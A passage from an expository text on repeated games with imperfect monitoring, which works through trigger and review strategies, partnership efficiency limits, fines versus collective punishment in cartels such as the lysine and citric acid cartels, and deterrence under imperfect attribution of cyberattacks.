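| 3 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 23 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The strictest test misses almost 98 per cent of defections, yet it gives the best payoff, because a reading low enough to trigger punishment is 17 times more likely after defection than after cooperation. The parties make up for the low detection rate with a punishment in which each loses 23 periods' worth of cooperation. Only very patient parties value future cooperation enough for the loss to be that large. Patience therefore lets the parties choose a trigger with fewer false alarms, although it doesn't change the best payoff under a given trigger.

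This makes a strong case for rare, severe punishment in the model, but probably a weaker one outside it. The parties have to know how often extreme readings occur when everyone complies, and these are the readings they have seen least often. If readings below the strictest trigger occur in 1 per cent of compliant periods instead of 0.13 per cent, the average payoff falls from 0.97 to about 0.81, even if everyone keeps complying. The same number of extra alarms would lower the average payoff under the first trigger by only about 0.01. Someone who distrusts the estimate of the false-alarm rate may reasonably prefer a milder punishment, although it will fall on compliant parties more often.

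### A partnership that patience cannot make efficient

In these examples the parties took the quality of the signal as given. In *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*, Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986) found that two partners who can improve signal quality by working harder still lose a lot.

The partners run one project after another. Each chooses how much effort to put in, and neither can see the other's choice, but both see whether the project succeeds. The probability of success is the sum of their efforts, up to a maximum of 1. Success gives each partner a payoff of 1. In the case that Radner and colleagues illustrate, an effort of *a* reduces a partner's payoff by 2.8*a*².

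If the partners run only one project, each puts in an effort of about 0.18. The project succeeds 36 per cent of the time and each partner's expected payoff is 0.268. If both raised their effort to about 0.36, the success rate would rise to 71 per cent and each partner's expected payoff to 0.357. But each bears the full cost of its own effort and gets only half the benefit, so each is tempted to do less.

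In a repeated partnership, the partners could try to deter slacking by punishing themselves after a failure. But even when both put in the efficient effort, 29 per cent of projects fail through bad luck. To remove the incentive to slack, each failure would have to reduce each partner's payoff by as much as a success is worth. The expected loss from punishment is then 0.286 per project, which reduces the payoff from 0.357 to about 0.07, less than they would get with no agreement.

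More generally, if the punishment is just large enough to sustain an effort of a from each partner, their payoff is

v = 1 − 5.6a + 8.4a².

This curve is U-shaped between the one-project effort and an effort of one half, so the best payoff is at one of the two ends. At the lower end, the partners don't punish failure and get 0.268. At the upper end, the project always succeeds, and they get 0.30. A failure there would prove that somebody had slacked, so there are no false punishments. The partners deliberately overwork because it makes the signal perfect, and the extra effort lowers their payoff by about a sixth of the efficient payoff.

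This arrangement is an equilibrium if the partners return to the one-project effort for ever after the first failure and the discount factor is at least about 0.982. Greater patience doesn't improve on it. Radner and colleagues proved that the partners' average payoff can't exceed 0.30 in any equilibrium, however close the discount factor is to 1. Dividing the work unequally doesn't make efficiency possible either, because every efficient division gives an average of at least 0.301. Efficient outcomes become possible only if the partners don't discount the future at all, because a loss over any limited number of projects then has no effect on their long-run average.

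The argument for the limit resembles Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti's. After a success, the partners can't expect more than the best equilibrium payoff, so a failure has to make them worse off. A failure doesn't reveal which partner was responsible, and reducing one partner's payoff while raising the other's would give the favoured partner a reason to slack. Radner and colleagues contrast this with an owner who can't observe a manager's effort but whose own conduct is visible. The owner's share can rise when the manager's falls, so a sufficiently patient pair can get close to efficiency.

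Sugaya and Wolitzky found how far patience can compensate for poor evidence in general. In any equilibrium, whether the signals are public or private, a party's gain from deviating satisfies

gain ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance].

Payoff variance measures how much the party's payoff varies during the game. Detectability measures how much the deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. With one good and one bad signal, detectability equals (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)) when everyone would otherwise comply. In the first table, it falls from 4.3 at a false-alarm rate of 0.05 to 0.04 at a rate of 0.4, so by this measure the evidence is about a hundred times weaker at the higher rate.

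The bound rules out cooperation when detectability is very small compared with 1 − δ. It loosens without limit as δ approaches 1, so it doesn't explain why the partners remain stuck at 0.30. Sugaya and Wolitzky's positive result, that patient parties can cooperate almost without loss, assumes public monitoring with a separate signal of each party's action, whereas the partners have only one signal between them.

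## Collecting more evidence before punishing

The parties in the last section decided after each signal whether to punish. They could instead use a review strategy, in which they cooperate for a fixed number of periods whatever the signals, then count the bad signals and punish only if there are too many.

Suppose the signal is bad in 20 per cent of periods when both parties comply and in 50 per cent when one defects. Suppose also that there is no discounting, so a loss next year counts as much as a loss today. If the parties punish after each bad signal, the formula for a single signal gives a punishment of about 3.3 times the temptation g and a loss to each party of about 0.67g per period. If they instead review ten periods at a time and punish only after five or more bad signals, two parties who comply throughout fail 3.3 per cent of reviews.

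A single defection changes whether the parties punish only if it produces a bad signal that compliance would not have produced and the other nine periods contain exactly four bad signals, so that the extra one makes five. The probabilities of these two events are 30 per cent and 6.6 per cent, so one defection raises the chance of punishment by about two percentage points, and the loss from punishment must be about 50g to deter it. The table also shows a more extreme rule, under which the parties punish only if all ten signals are bad.

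| | After each bad signal | After 5 or more of 10 | After 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 20% per period | 3.3% per block | 1 in 10 million per block |
| Increase caused by one defection | 30 points | 2.0 points | 0.000015 points |
| Punishment needed | 3.3g | 50g | 6.5 million g |
| Loss from false punishment, per period | 0.67g | 0.17g | 0.07g |

With a temptation of 0.5, the five-signal review raises each party's average payoff from 0.67 to 0.92.

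The review is less wasteful because one punishment deters defection in ten different periods. In each of them, a party has to worry that its own bad signal will be the fifth. The review gives weaker evidence about any particular defection, since a failed review is only 1.6 times as likely after one defection as after none, whereas a single bad signal is 2.5 times as likely.

Although a party can suffer only one punishment per block, each further defection increases its risk of being punished. The second defection adds 2.9 percentage points and the third adds 4.0, because each bad signal makes the next more likely to be decisive. A party that defects in all ten periods gains 10g but fails the review 62 per cent of the time, which increases its average loss from punishment by 30g.

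The parties need a lot to lose. With a temptation of 0.5, a punishment of 50g takes away 25 periods' worth of cooperation, and it may come ten periods after the defection. The ten-signal rule would save a little more, but it would require a punishment of 6.5 million times the temptation, and hardly any relationship is worth that much.

### What happens when the parties can see the score

The calculation assumes that nobody knows the count until the block ends. If the parties got a report after every period, then 93 per cent of the time they would see before the tenth period that the count was not four. The last signal could then make no difference, and each party would defect in that period.

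A party that sees the signals as they arrive can gain by defecting well before the last period. In a third of blocks, the first five signals are all good. A party that knew this could defect in all five remaining periods and gain 5g. It would fail the review only if all five remaining signals were bad, so its expected loss would be about 1.6g. Parties could therefore learn from an interim report when to defect, and the review works as calculated only if someone keeps the signals from both of them.

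Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, found a case where reviews work well even though the score is visible. A principal employs an agent and sees whether each task succeeds, but not how hard the agent worked. If they interact only once, the principal has to pay more for success than for failure, which exposes the agent to bad luck. Both would prefer a fixed wage and an agreed level of effort, but under a fixed wage the agent has no reason to work.

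In a long relationship, the principal can pay the fixed wage for R periods and then compare the number of successes with a quota. If the agent has met the quota, a new review begins; otherwise, the two go back to the one-period contract for a while before starting again. The quota is the number of successes expected at the agreed effort, less a margin for bad luck. Radner made this margin grow more slowly than R but faster than the square root of R.

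Suppose the agreed effort succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the margin is R raised to the power 0.75. In a review of 100 periods, the agent needs 49 successes out of an expected 80, and an honest agent fails at most 1.6 per cent of the time. In a review of 10,000 periods, the agent needs 7,000 successes out of an expected 8,000, and an honest agent fails at most 0.16 per cent of the time. Longer reviews fail honest agents less often and leave proportionally less room for idleness, provided the parties are patient enough to care about a penalty that far away.

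Radner's agent does respond to the score. It stops trying once it has met the quota or fallen too far behind to catch up. The principal, in turn, would like to stop paying the wage when it sees that the agent is about to coast. The agent deters this by threatening to work only for its immediate reward during the rest of the review and a further penalty period. Coasting does little harm in a long review, because the agent must first earn most of what the principal expected. Radner proved that a sufficiently patient pair can get as close as they like to the efficient outcome. He also suggested giving the agent a share of successes beyond the quota and lengthening the penalty for larger shortfalls, but he didn't know whether these changes would produce the best possible arrangement.

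Reviews can't raise the two partners' average payoff above 0.30, because the partners see every result immediately and that limit already covers strategies that wait and count failures.

### Why shorter periods can make cooperation harder

Under perfect monitoring, a lower interest rate, a shorter period between decisions and a shorter delay in reporting all make cooperation easier, because the future loss from defecting weighs more against the immediate gain. Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce showed in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (1991) that when monitoring is noisy, a lower interest rate still always makes cooperation easier, but shortening the period or speeding up the reports makes it harder if the interest rate is already low.

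Two partners make two sales a month on average if both work, and one if either shirks. The temptation is 0.5. They treat a period without sales as the bad signal. If they choose their effort once a month, a month without sales occurs 14 per cent of the time when both work and 37 per cent when one shirks, so the likelihood ratio is 2.7. The formula for a single signal then gives a best payoff of 0.71. If they choose their effort every week, a week without sales occurs 61 per cent of the time when both work and 78 per cent when one shirks, so the ratio falls to 1.28. Deterrence requires a ratio above 1.5, so they can't cooperate by punishing each other after bad weeks, however patient they are.

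The results differ when the informative events are bad ones. Suppose there is an average of one accident a month when both partners work and two when one shirks. Partners who choose their effort monthly can reserve punishment for months with four or more accidents, which are 7.5 times as likely when one partner shirks. Their payoff is 0.92, and each punishment reduces their total payoff by about four months' worth of cooperation.

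If the partners can choose their effort every hour, their payoff depends on when they learn about the accidents. If an insurer sends them one statement a month, they can keep the four-accident trigger, but they have to double the punishment, because shirking for an hour or two raises the chance of a fourth accident by less per hour than shirking all month does. Their payoff falls to about 0.85. If they hear of each accident within the hour and decide then whether to punish, they can no longer wait for four. Even a rule that required two accidents in the same hour would need a punishment as severe as losing 20 years of cooperation. If they can't impose a punishment that large, they have to punish single accidents, which are only twice as likely when someone shirks, and their payoff falls to about 0.5.

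A lower interest rate makes larger punishments possible without changing what the parties observe or when they observe it, so they can use stricter tests.

### When waiting gains little

In these examples a punishment hurts both parties and nobody gains what they lose, which is why having fewer false alarms helps so much. *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2025) studies games in which the parties can also shift future payoffs from one to another. It compares the best equilibria when everyone sees each signal with the best equilibria when only a mediator sees the signals and privately recommends actions. The mediator can run any kind of review.

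They found that patient parties gain surprisingly little from secrecy. Pooling the signals gives better evidence, but it also requires larger rewards and punishments. Small ones can mostly be transfers between the parties, while large ones force the parties to destroy more of the value they could have shared, which nearly offsets the benefit of better evidence.

When each party has a finite number of actions and everyone sees the signals, the payoff lost to imperfect monitoring shrinks in proportion to √(1 − δ). Hiding the signals can reduce this loss by at most a factor proportional to the square root of log(1/(1 − δ)). Raising δ from 0.99 to 0.9999 increases that square root from about 2.1 to about 3.0, while it cuts the loss tenfold even if everyone still sees the signals.

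Secrecy is therefore most valuable where transfers are impossible, as in the partnerships that Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce study. Parties who can make transfers have less reason to keep reviews secret and may reasonably prefer prompt feedback.

### Hypothesis tests inside a trigger strategy

A party that reviews many signals has to decide, as a statistician would, whether the data fit the hypothesis that everyone complied. Capitaine and colleagues build such tests into a trigger strategy. They cite the real example of anti-doping rules, under which authorities compare an athlete's blood values over time with natural variation and impose sanctions only when innocence is sufficiently unlikely.

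In their model, the parties agree to choose their actions at random with set probabilities, and everyone sees the actions chosen. If a party has agreed to choose A half the time, a long run of A may show that it broke the agreement, though a single A cannot. The parties cooperate until a test rejects the hypothesis that everyone is complying, and then punish permanently. The two tests they propose have almost opposite strengths.

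The anytime-valid test lets the parties check the evidence after every round without accumulating false alarms. It relies on an e-process, which is like the winnings of a gambler who bets against compliance. The gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets each round at odds that are fair if the party complies. Suppose the party has so far chosen A 70 per cent of the time instead of the agreed 50. The gambler's stake is then multiplied by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, if the next choice is A, and by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, if it isn't. The stake doesn't grow on average if the party complies. But if the party really chooses A 70 per cent of the time, then once the gambler has learned this, the stake typically grows by 8 or 9 per cent a round and increases 200-fold in about 65 rounds.

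A theorem that Jean Ville proved in 1939 implies that a stake of 1, bet repeatedly at fair odds, has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200. If two parties test each other this way and punish only when the stake reaches 200, the chance that either ever starts a false punishment is therefore at most 1 per cent, however long they play. Under the grim trigger with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, by contrast, a false punishment is eventually certain. Cutting the risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would delay detection in this example by only about 28 rounds.

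This test is guaranteed to deter only stationary deviations, in which a party departs from the agreement in the same way every round. A party could comply for thousands of rounds and then start cheating. Because the gambler's estimate averages over the whole record, it would take a long time to change, and the cheat could profit in the meantime. An agent who coasts after meeting a quota poses much the same problem.

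The batch test judges each block of rounds on its own, so a good record in earlier blocks doesn't protect anyone in later ones. At the end of a block, the parties compare each action's frequency with its agreed probability, and punish if the difference is too large. Capitaine and colleagues show that, if the parties are patient enough, this deters every kind of deviation that would gain more than a small tolerated amount.

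But each block brings another chance of a false alarm. If the parties randomize and the test has a strict enough threshold, a false punishment will eventually happen with probability 1, though it is likely to take a very long time. For two parties with two actions each and a tolerance of one tenth of the payoff range, the formula in the proof gives blocks of about 1.1 million rounds, with a false-alarm rate below three in a billion per block. The length of the blocks is probably the bigger practical problem, since the parties must value a payoff a million rounds away almost as much as one now. Shorter blocks may well work, but the proof doesn't show that they do.

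Both results use a weaker notion of equilibrium, which ignores gains below a small tolerance. For the anytime test it also ignores deviations that aren't stationary, and for the batch test it ignores what the parties would do after sufficiently unlikely events. Suppose an honest party's random choices have come up A far too often by the middle of a block. The party knows it will almost certainly fail the test, so it has nothing to lose by defecting until the block ends, just as Radner's agent gives up when the quota is out of reach. A standard analysis would require the agreement to hold even then. The weaker notion leaves such cases out because they are rare. That seems reasonable for calculating average payoffs, but less so when fairness matters, because these are the cases in which innocent parties are about to suffer. Capitaine and colleagues suggest the anytime test for parties who care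 about fairness or dislike risk.

### How much information cooperation needs

A better test can't make up for too little information. The 2023 bound by Sugaya and Wolitzky relates a party's incentives to patience, detectability and payoff variance. It applies to every possible review, even one run by a neutral mediator who sees all the signals and hides them from the parties.

The bound grows only with the square root of δ/(1 − δ), because the same future payoffs must provide incentives in many periods. When δ is 0.99, a party's future is worth about 100 times its payoff in one period. If the parties review 100 periods together, random variation in the count is around 10, so the chance that any one signal decides the result is about one in ten. The incentive in each period is therefore only about ten times as strong as a single period's payoff. The parties could make one period's signal matter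 more only by making the others matter less.

Sugaya and Wolitzky apply the bound to a prisoner's dilemma in which g and ℓ are both 1 and a record shows each party's action correctly with probability π. The share of periods in which both cooperate, with later periods weighted by the discount factor, is at most

1 − (2/5) × (1 − δ)/δ × π(1 − π)/(2π − 1)².

When δ is 0.9 and the record is 60 per cent accurate, the limit is 73 per cent. At 55 per cent accuracy the expression is negative, so the parties can't cooperate at all. Raising δ to 0.99 lifts the limit to 90 per cent at that accuracy. When accuracy is close to 50 per cent, halving its margin above 50 means that the parties need about a quarter of the discount rate to keep the same limit.

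Larger groups need more information. If nobody ever made a mistake, a single alarm that sounded whenever anyone defected could deter defection in a group of any size, since each member would know that defecting would set it off. But if each member defects by mistake 1 per cent of the time, the alarm sounds in about 10 per cent of periods with ten members and 63 per cent with 100. With 1,000 members it sounds in practically all periods, so one more defection makes almost no difference to whether it sounds.

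Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) show in *Repeated Games with Many Players* that no other single alarm would do better in a large enough group. They measure a signal by its channel capacity, the most it can reduce uncertainty about what the individual members did. Capacity can't exceed the logarithm of the number of values the signal can take. If each member's conduct includes some independent noise, cooperation is impossible when capacity per member is much smaller than the discount rate, 1 − δ. A group ten times as large therefore needs roughly ten times as much information, or a discount rate one-tenth as large. A market price carries a limited amount of information however many firms there are, while a ratings website that scores every seller separately gathers more information as sellers join.

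The requirement is nearly exact if the group can punish members individually. It can then check a few members at random and publish what each did. Suppose a group of 1,000 audits ten members per period and punishes only those it finds at fault. Each member has a 1 per cent chance of being audited, so a punishment of about 102g deters defection. Each member loses only 0.01g per period on average to false punishment.

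Collective punishment works far worse, even with much better information. If the same group counts all the failures in every period, about ten on average, and punishes everyone when there are 20 or more, each punishment has to reduce every member's payoff by about 280g, and false alarms reduce it by about 0.94g per period. Raising the trigger to 30 failures roughly halves the loss from false alarms, but each punishment then has to reduce every member's payoff by over two million times g. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that when everyone's future payoffs rise and fall together, the patience needed for cooperation grows exponentially with the size of the group. They note that large cartels don't seem to rely on the fear of a price war. The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a legal cartel with more than 7,000 members, monitors each member's sales and can impound rule-breakers' syrup and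 ultimately seize their farms.

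## Punishing the suspected party instead of everyone

A price war costs every member of a cartel money, and none of them receives what the others lose. A fine that one member pays to the others leaves their combined profit unchanged. Either can deter cheating, because what matters to a firm is how much it expects to lose, not who receives the money. So if the parties can tell whom to suspect, they can transfer profit from the suspect to the others instead of starting a price war. Cutting a firm's sales quota has much the same effect as a fine, provided the other firms make the sales it gives up.

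### Telling one party's defection from another's

Suppose two parties, A and B, each have an alarm. At most one alarm sounds in a period, and both parties hear it.

| | No alarm | A's alarm | B's alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| A defects | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| B defects | 45% | 5% | 50% |

The temptation is again 0.5. If both parties stopped cooperating for a while after either alarm, the false-alarm rate would be 10 per cent, the detection rate 55 per cent and the best average payoff 0.889. Suppose each party instead pays the other a fine F when its own alarm sounds. A compliant party pays the fine 5 per cent of the time and receives it 5 per cent of the time, so it breaks even on average. A party that defects pays 50 per cent of the time and still receives 5 per cent of the time, so it expects to lose 0.45F. A fine of about 1.1 is enough to deter it. The parties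 keep cooperating after every alarm, and each earns the full payoff of 1 on average.

The parties also have to be willing to pay. If a refusal ends cooperation forever, a party that owes 1.1 will pay as long as the discount factor is at least 0.53. Everyone can see whether a party has paid, so this threat produces no false alarms. Wolitzky uses the same scheme to show that two partners with separate signals can cooperate with no loss.

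Now suppose both alarms respond equally to a defection by either party.

| | No alarm | A's alarm | B's alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| A defects | 45% | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| B defects | 45% | 27.5% | 27.5% |

An alarm is still equally strong evidence that somebody defected, but it doesn't show who. The fine no longer deters anyone, because defecting raises a party's chance of paying and its chance of receiving by the same amount. No other system of transfers would work, because a defection by A must reduce the amount A can expect to receive from B, while a defection by B must increase it. Both defections produce the same signal probabilities, so they must change that amount in the same way. The parties can again punish only by destroying value, and their payoff is 0.889. Radner and colleagues' two partners have the same problem, because a failed project doesn't show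 which of them slacked.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, turned the contrast into a general theorem. Their central condition is that there are combinations of actions from which, for any two players, no deviation by one leads to the same signal probabilities as a deviation by the other. The condition is stricter than it sounds because a player can also deviate only some of the time. If a single alarm sounded 50 per cent of the time when A defected and 30 per cent when B did, A could produce the same probabilities as B by defecting in 56 per cent of periods. When each party has two actions, the signal therefore needs at least three possible values. Under conditions of this kind, sufficiently patient players can reach almost any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the others could hold it to. In the prisoner's dilemma,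 that includes outcomes as close to full cooperation as they like. (Songzi Du later found that the proof of one lemma was wrong. The lemma itself is true, and an *Erratum* gives a correct proof.)

The theorem doesn't require money, because A can compensate B by cooperating in some later periods while B defects. Such periods usually waste some value, but the parties need few of them if they keep a running account, because fines against A and fines against B mostly cancel. Wolitzky's lectures show that the loss from transferring value this way goes to zero as the discount factor approaches 1.

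"Sufficiently patient" can be a demanding requirement, however. Suppose a defection by A sets off A's alarm 28 per cent of the time and B's 27 per cent, and a defection by B does the reverse. The theorem still applies, but defecting costs a party only 0.01F on average, so the fine F has to be 50 instead of 1.1. A party will pay that much only if its discount factor is at least 0.98.

The parties must also know the probabilities in the table. *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2010) extends the approach to players who are unsure how signals depend on actions, but it needs further conditions on what the signals can distinguish.

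### Who pays after a false alarm

Fines avoid the waste of price wars, but they too fall only on parties that complied, and each fine gives the other party money it did not earn.

If the fine is small and the alarms treat both parties alike, this may not matter much. With a fine of 1.1, each party pays about five fines in 100 periods, and luck typically leaves one ahead by three or four periods' worth of cooperation. With a fine of 50, the typical gap is about 158 periods' worth, more than either party earns by cooperating for all 100 periods. Few people would call that arrangement fair, even though both parties still average 1 over the long run.

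The fines also may not even out over time, even if both parties always comply. Suppose A's alarm has a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent and B's only 2 per cent, while both detect half of all defections. A pays more often, and its fine has to be larger (1.25 against 1.04) because its alarm is weaker evidence of defection. A then averages 0.90 per period and B 1.10. B could correct this by paying A a fixed 0.10 every period regardless of the alarms, which wouldn't affect either party's reason to comply. But the parties would have to know that the alarms were biased, and B would have to agree to give up its advantage.

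Fines also give the party that collects them a reason to influence the evidence if it can, because it profits when the other party is wrongly punished. Price wars don't create this motive, because a firm that starts one on bad evidence loses along with its rivals.

### How the lysine and citric acid cartels paid compensation

In the early 1990s, the five major producers of lysine, an additive for pig and poultry feed, formed a global cartel. They negotiated prices privately with industrial customers, so no firm could see what its rivals charged or sold. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes how the cartel enforced a sales quota for each firm. For 1992, Ajinomoto of Japan had a quota of 73,500 tons, and Archer Daniels Midland of the United States had one of 48,000. The firms reported their sales to Kanji Mimoto of Ajinomoto, who prepared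 monthly scorecards for the cartel's quarterly meetings. A firm that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from firms that had sold less than theirs.

Five citric acid producers ran a similar system from 1991 to 1995, with quotas set as market shares. At a meeting in November 1991, they decided that Haarmann and Reimer had to buy 7,000 tons from Archer Daniels Midland. Such purchases work like fines as long as the price is above the cost of production, and they aroused little suspicion because competitors in these markets often bought from one another. An international steel cartel had used open payments in 1926. A country that exceeded its quota paid $4 a ton into a common fund, and a country that fell short received $2 a ton.

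In Harrington and Skrzypacz's model, each firm pays a fixed amount for every unit it reports having sold, split equally among the other firms. With five firms and a payment of $100 a ton, a firm that sells a ton pays $100, but it would have received $25 if a rival had made the sale. Taking a ton from a rival therefore costs the firm $125, and the firms can set the payment so that undercutting the agreed price is unprofitable. A firm that makes a fifth of the sales breaks even on the payments.

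A compliant firm that happens to attract extra customers also has to pay, but this false punishment is mild. In the simplest version of the model, where competing firms add a fixed mark-up to their costs, the firm loses only part of its windfall because it keeps the ordinary competitive mark-up on the extra tons after paying.

Punishing only the suspected firm is difficult because the evidence comes from the firms that would have to pay, and a firm saves $100 for each ton it hides. Even if a firm backs its reported sales with invoices, no document can prove that it made no others. The lysine producer Cheil told the European Commission that it had given the other producers misleading figures, and Ajinomoto, which kept the scorecard, hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors.

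If the firms knew total demand, they could threaten to end the cartel whenever reported sales fell short of it. When they don't know it, Harrington and Skrzypacz have to bring back collective punishment. In their model, the cartel is more likely to collapse when the firms report lower total sales, so a firm that hides a ton saves the payment but risks its future profits. Honest firms run the same risk when demand really is low.

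Patience doesn't remove this loss. In the simplest version, with five firms, the cartel loses a share of its extra profit equal to four times the percentage by which the highest possible demand exceeds the average. If demand can be at most 5 per cent above average, the firms lose a fifth of the extra profit. At 25 per cent they lose all of it, and this scheme can't support collusion.

Other schemes may do better. Harrington and Skrzypacz give a two-firm example in which demand never falls below a known minimum and the firms need no collapses. Their evidence for quotas, reports and compensation is also much stronger than their evidence for the threat of collapse, which the cartels' members seem rarely to have discussed. Harrington and Skrzypacz assume that members understood the threat anyway. The citric acid cartel hired Swiss auditors to check the reports. Better auditing should reduce the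 need for collective punishment, although a firm can hide sales from auditors too.

### Blaming the wrong party

Cartel members at least knew which firm had filed each report, but the victim of a cyberattack may not know who is responsible. In 1998, the United States traced intrusions into military computers to Abu Dhabi, initially blamed Iraq and sent a strike team. The attackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

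*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses this case to illustrate misidentification, in which the defender blames the wrong attacker. The paper distinguishes misidentification from a false alarm, when there was no attack, and from a detection failure, when the defender misses a real one.

The model has one defender and several potential attackers, at most one of which gets an opportunity to attack. That attacker privately knows how much it would gain. The defender then sees a signal and decides whether to retaliate, and against whom. Retaliation lowers its target's payoff by 1. The defender gains y by retaliating against a guilty attacker and loses 1 − y by retaliating against an innocent one, so it retaliates when it thinks the probability that the suspect is guilty is above 1 − y. An attacker with an opportunity attacks if its gain is larger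 than the resulting increase in its own risk of retaliation. That increase is again q − p, but p and q are now probabilities of retaliation rather than of a bad signal.

The defender acts on what it believes after the event, whereas a cartel member in Green and Porter's model follows an agreed rule. Since attacks do happen, some of the defender's suspicions are correct.

Those beliefs link the attackers. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after any sign of an attack and suspects the others less. The others then face less retaliation for their attacks, so they attack as often as before or more often. This doesn't escalate without end, because suspicion depends on how aggressive the attackers are relative to one another. If all of them attacked twice as often, none would become less suspect. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model has only one equilibrium.

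An attacker can also deliberately make its attack look like someone else's. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In an extension of the model, one attacker can imitate others. Other things equal, it prefers to imitate attackers that are aggressive and easy to detect and identify, because the defender has good reason to believe evidence that points to them.

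### When better evidence weakens deterrence

Baliga and colleagues prove that four kinds of change never make any attacker attack more often:

- The defender has fewer false alarms, and the signals that follow real attacks stay the same.
- It detects attacks that it used to miss, through a signal that never led it to retaliate against anyone but the true attacker.
- It detects a larger share of all attacks, and its ability to identify the attacker doesn't depend on whether detection improves.
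- It stops detecting some attacks that it used to notice but for which it never retaliated against the true attacker.

The last of these is counterintuitive. The reason is that when the defender detects an attack but can't attribute it to the right attacker, the defender's evidence against the others becomes less convincing.

Other improvements can backfire. In one hypothetical example, Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. It then gets better at detecting Israeli attacks, but the newly detected ones look as if they came from Saudi Arabia.

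| Attack by | Undetected | Looks Israeli | Looks Saudi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, before the improvement | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Israel, after the improvement | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Saudi Arabia, before and after | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Before the improvement, Israel attacks at 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 per cent. An attack that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi, and one that looks Israeli has a 76 per cent chance of being Israeli, so Iran retaliates after both. After the improvement, an attack that looks Saudi would be Saudi only 38 per cent of the time at the old rates of attack, so Iran stops retaliating after such attacks, and Saudi Arabia attacks whenever it can. The extra Saudi attacks reduce the probability that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli to 62 per cent. Iran then stops retaliating after Israeli-looking attacks too, and both countries attack at every opportunity.

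Deterrence can weaken when the defender's information improves in every respect, even if there is only one attacker. Suppose an alarm sounds after 75 per cent of attacks and in 25 per cent of cases without one. With the payoffs Baliga and colleagues choose, the attacker attacks a quarter of the time and the defender retaliates after two thirds of alarms. The defender then learns to recognise a piece of code that only this attacker uses, and finds it in a third of the attacks that set off the alarm. An alarm without the code is now weaker evidence of an attack, because a real attack might have revealed the code. The defender retaliates after only a third of those alarms, and the attacker now attacks a third of the time.

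In this example, mistaken retaliation falls from 12.5 per cent of periods to 5.6 per cent. The defender is still worse off if it loses more than 0.5 from an attack, where 1 is the extra loss from retaliating against an innocent party instead of a guilty one. Someone who cares mainly about false punishment might still prefer the better evidence.

These results assume that attackers know how good the defender's information is and that the defender decides whether to retaliate only after the event. If the defender can commit in advance, no attacker attacks more often than before, and each faces more retaliation after at least one signal, though not necessarily after every signal. In another of the paper's examples, one signal is equally likely whether or not there was an attack. Without commitment, the defender retaliates after this signal half the time, because attacks are frequent enough to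 make the suspect look guilty anyway, but this retaliation deters no attacks. With commitment, the defender ignores that signal and retaliates more often after the informative one, which deters the attacker whenever the gain from attacking is small.

A committed defender gains most from threatening attackers whose attacks are easy to attribute, or who are nearly indifferent about attacking, because a little more retaliation is most likely to change what they do. It therefore shouldn't simply concentrate on its most aggressive opponents.

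Having a milder punishment available can also undermine deterrence. Baliga and colleagues find that when a defender gains a weaker weapon and is unsure who attacked, it may use that weapon where it would otherwise have used a stronger one. The defender can then gain by committing never to use the weaker weapon. Adding a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence in their model, though they leave out wider dangers such as making nuclear retaliation seem normal.

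## When each party sees its own signal, and how much to forgive

In Stigler's cartel model, each firm sees only its own sales, so a firm that starts a price war can't count on the others to join in. This uncertainty can remove the reason to punish.

### Why a party would ignore a bad signal

A and B again play the prisoner's dilemma, with a temptation g of 0.5, a loss ℓ of 0.5 for cooperating alone and a discount factor of 0.5. Each party gets a private signal of the other's last action, and the signal is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The errors are independent, so A can't infer from its own signal what B saw. Both follow grim trigger.

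Suppose A sees a bad signal after the first period. It can reason as follows:

1. Grim trigger tells B to cooperate in the first period, so the signal must have been wrong.
2. A cooperated too, so there is a 90 per cent chance that B saw a good signal and will cooperate again.
3. If A starts punishing now, B will probably notice and cooperation will end. If A carries on as if nothing had happened, cooperation will probably continue.

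Ignoring the signal gives A an average payoff of about 0.77, against 0.71 for punishing. The gap is wider when A is more patient. At a discount factor of 0.9, A gets 0.36 by ignoring the signal and 0.15 by punishing. But B can predict that A will ignore its first signal, so B can defect in the first period without being punished. A can do the same, so grim trigger is not an equilibrium. Dvorak and Fehrler (2018) explain in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty* that the parties' wish to ignore bad signals removes the threat that was supposed to deter defection.

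The firms in Green and Porter's model also know that a low price is due to bad luck, but they punish anyway because each expects the others to. A private signal gives a party no reason to expect that the others will punish.

The argument is weaker if the signals are correlated, because a party that has seen a bad signal then has some reason to think the other saw one too. *Efficient Collusion with Private Monitoring* (Kosenok, 2005) cites a result by Mailath and Morris that parties can cooperate almost fully if they nearly always see the same thing. In other models the correlation depends on what the parties do, which gives them something to react to. *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information* (Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024) studies a signal of that kind in the laboratory.

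The argument also fails if noise alone can't produce some signals, though most noise isn't limited in this way. In Kosenok's model, two firms each see their own price, which random shocks can move only within fixed limits. A firm that sees a price below those limits knows that its rival produced too much. It responds by producing a lot in the next period, which pushes the rival's price below the limits as well, so both know that the punishment has begun. If the limits are narrow enough, the firms can produce the monopoly output in every period at any discount factor of at least 9/17, as under perfect monitoring, and they never punish each other falsely.

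### Randomizing at the start

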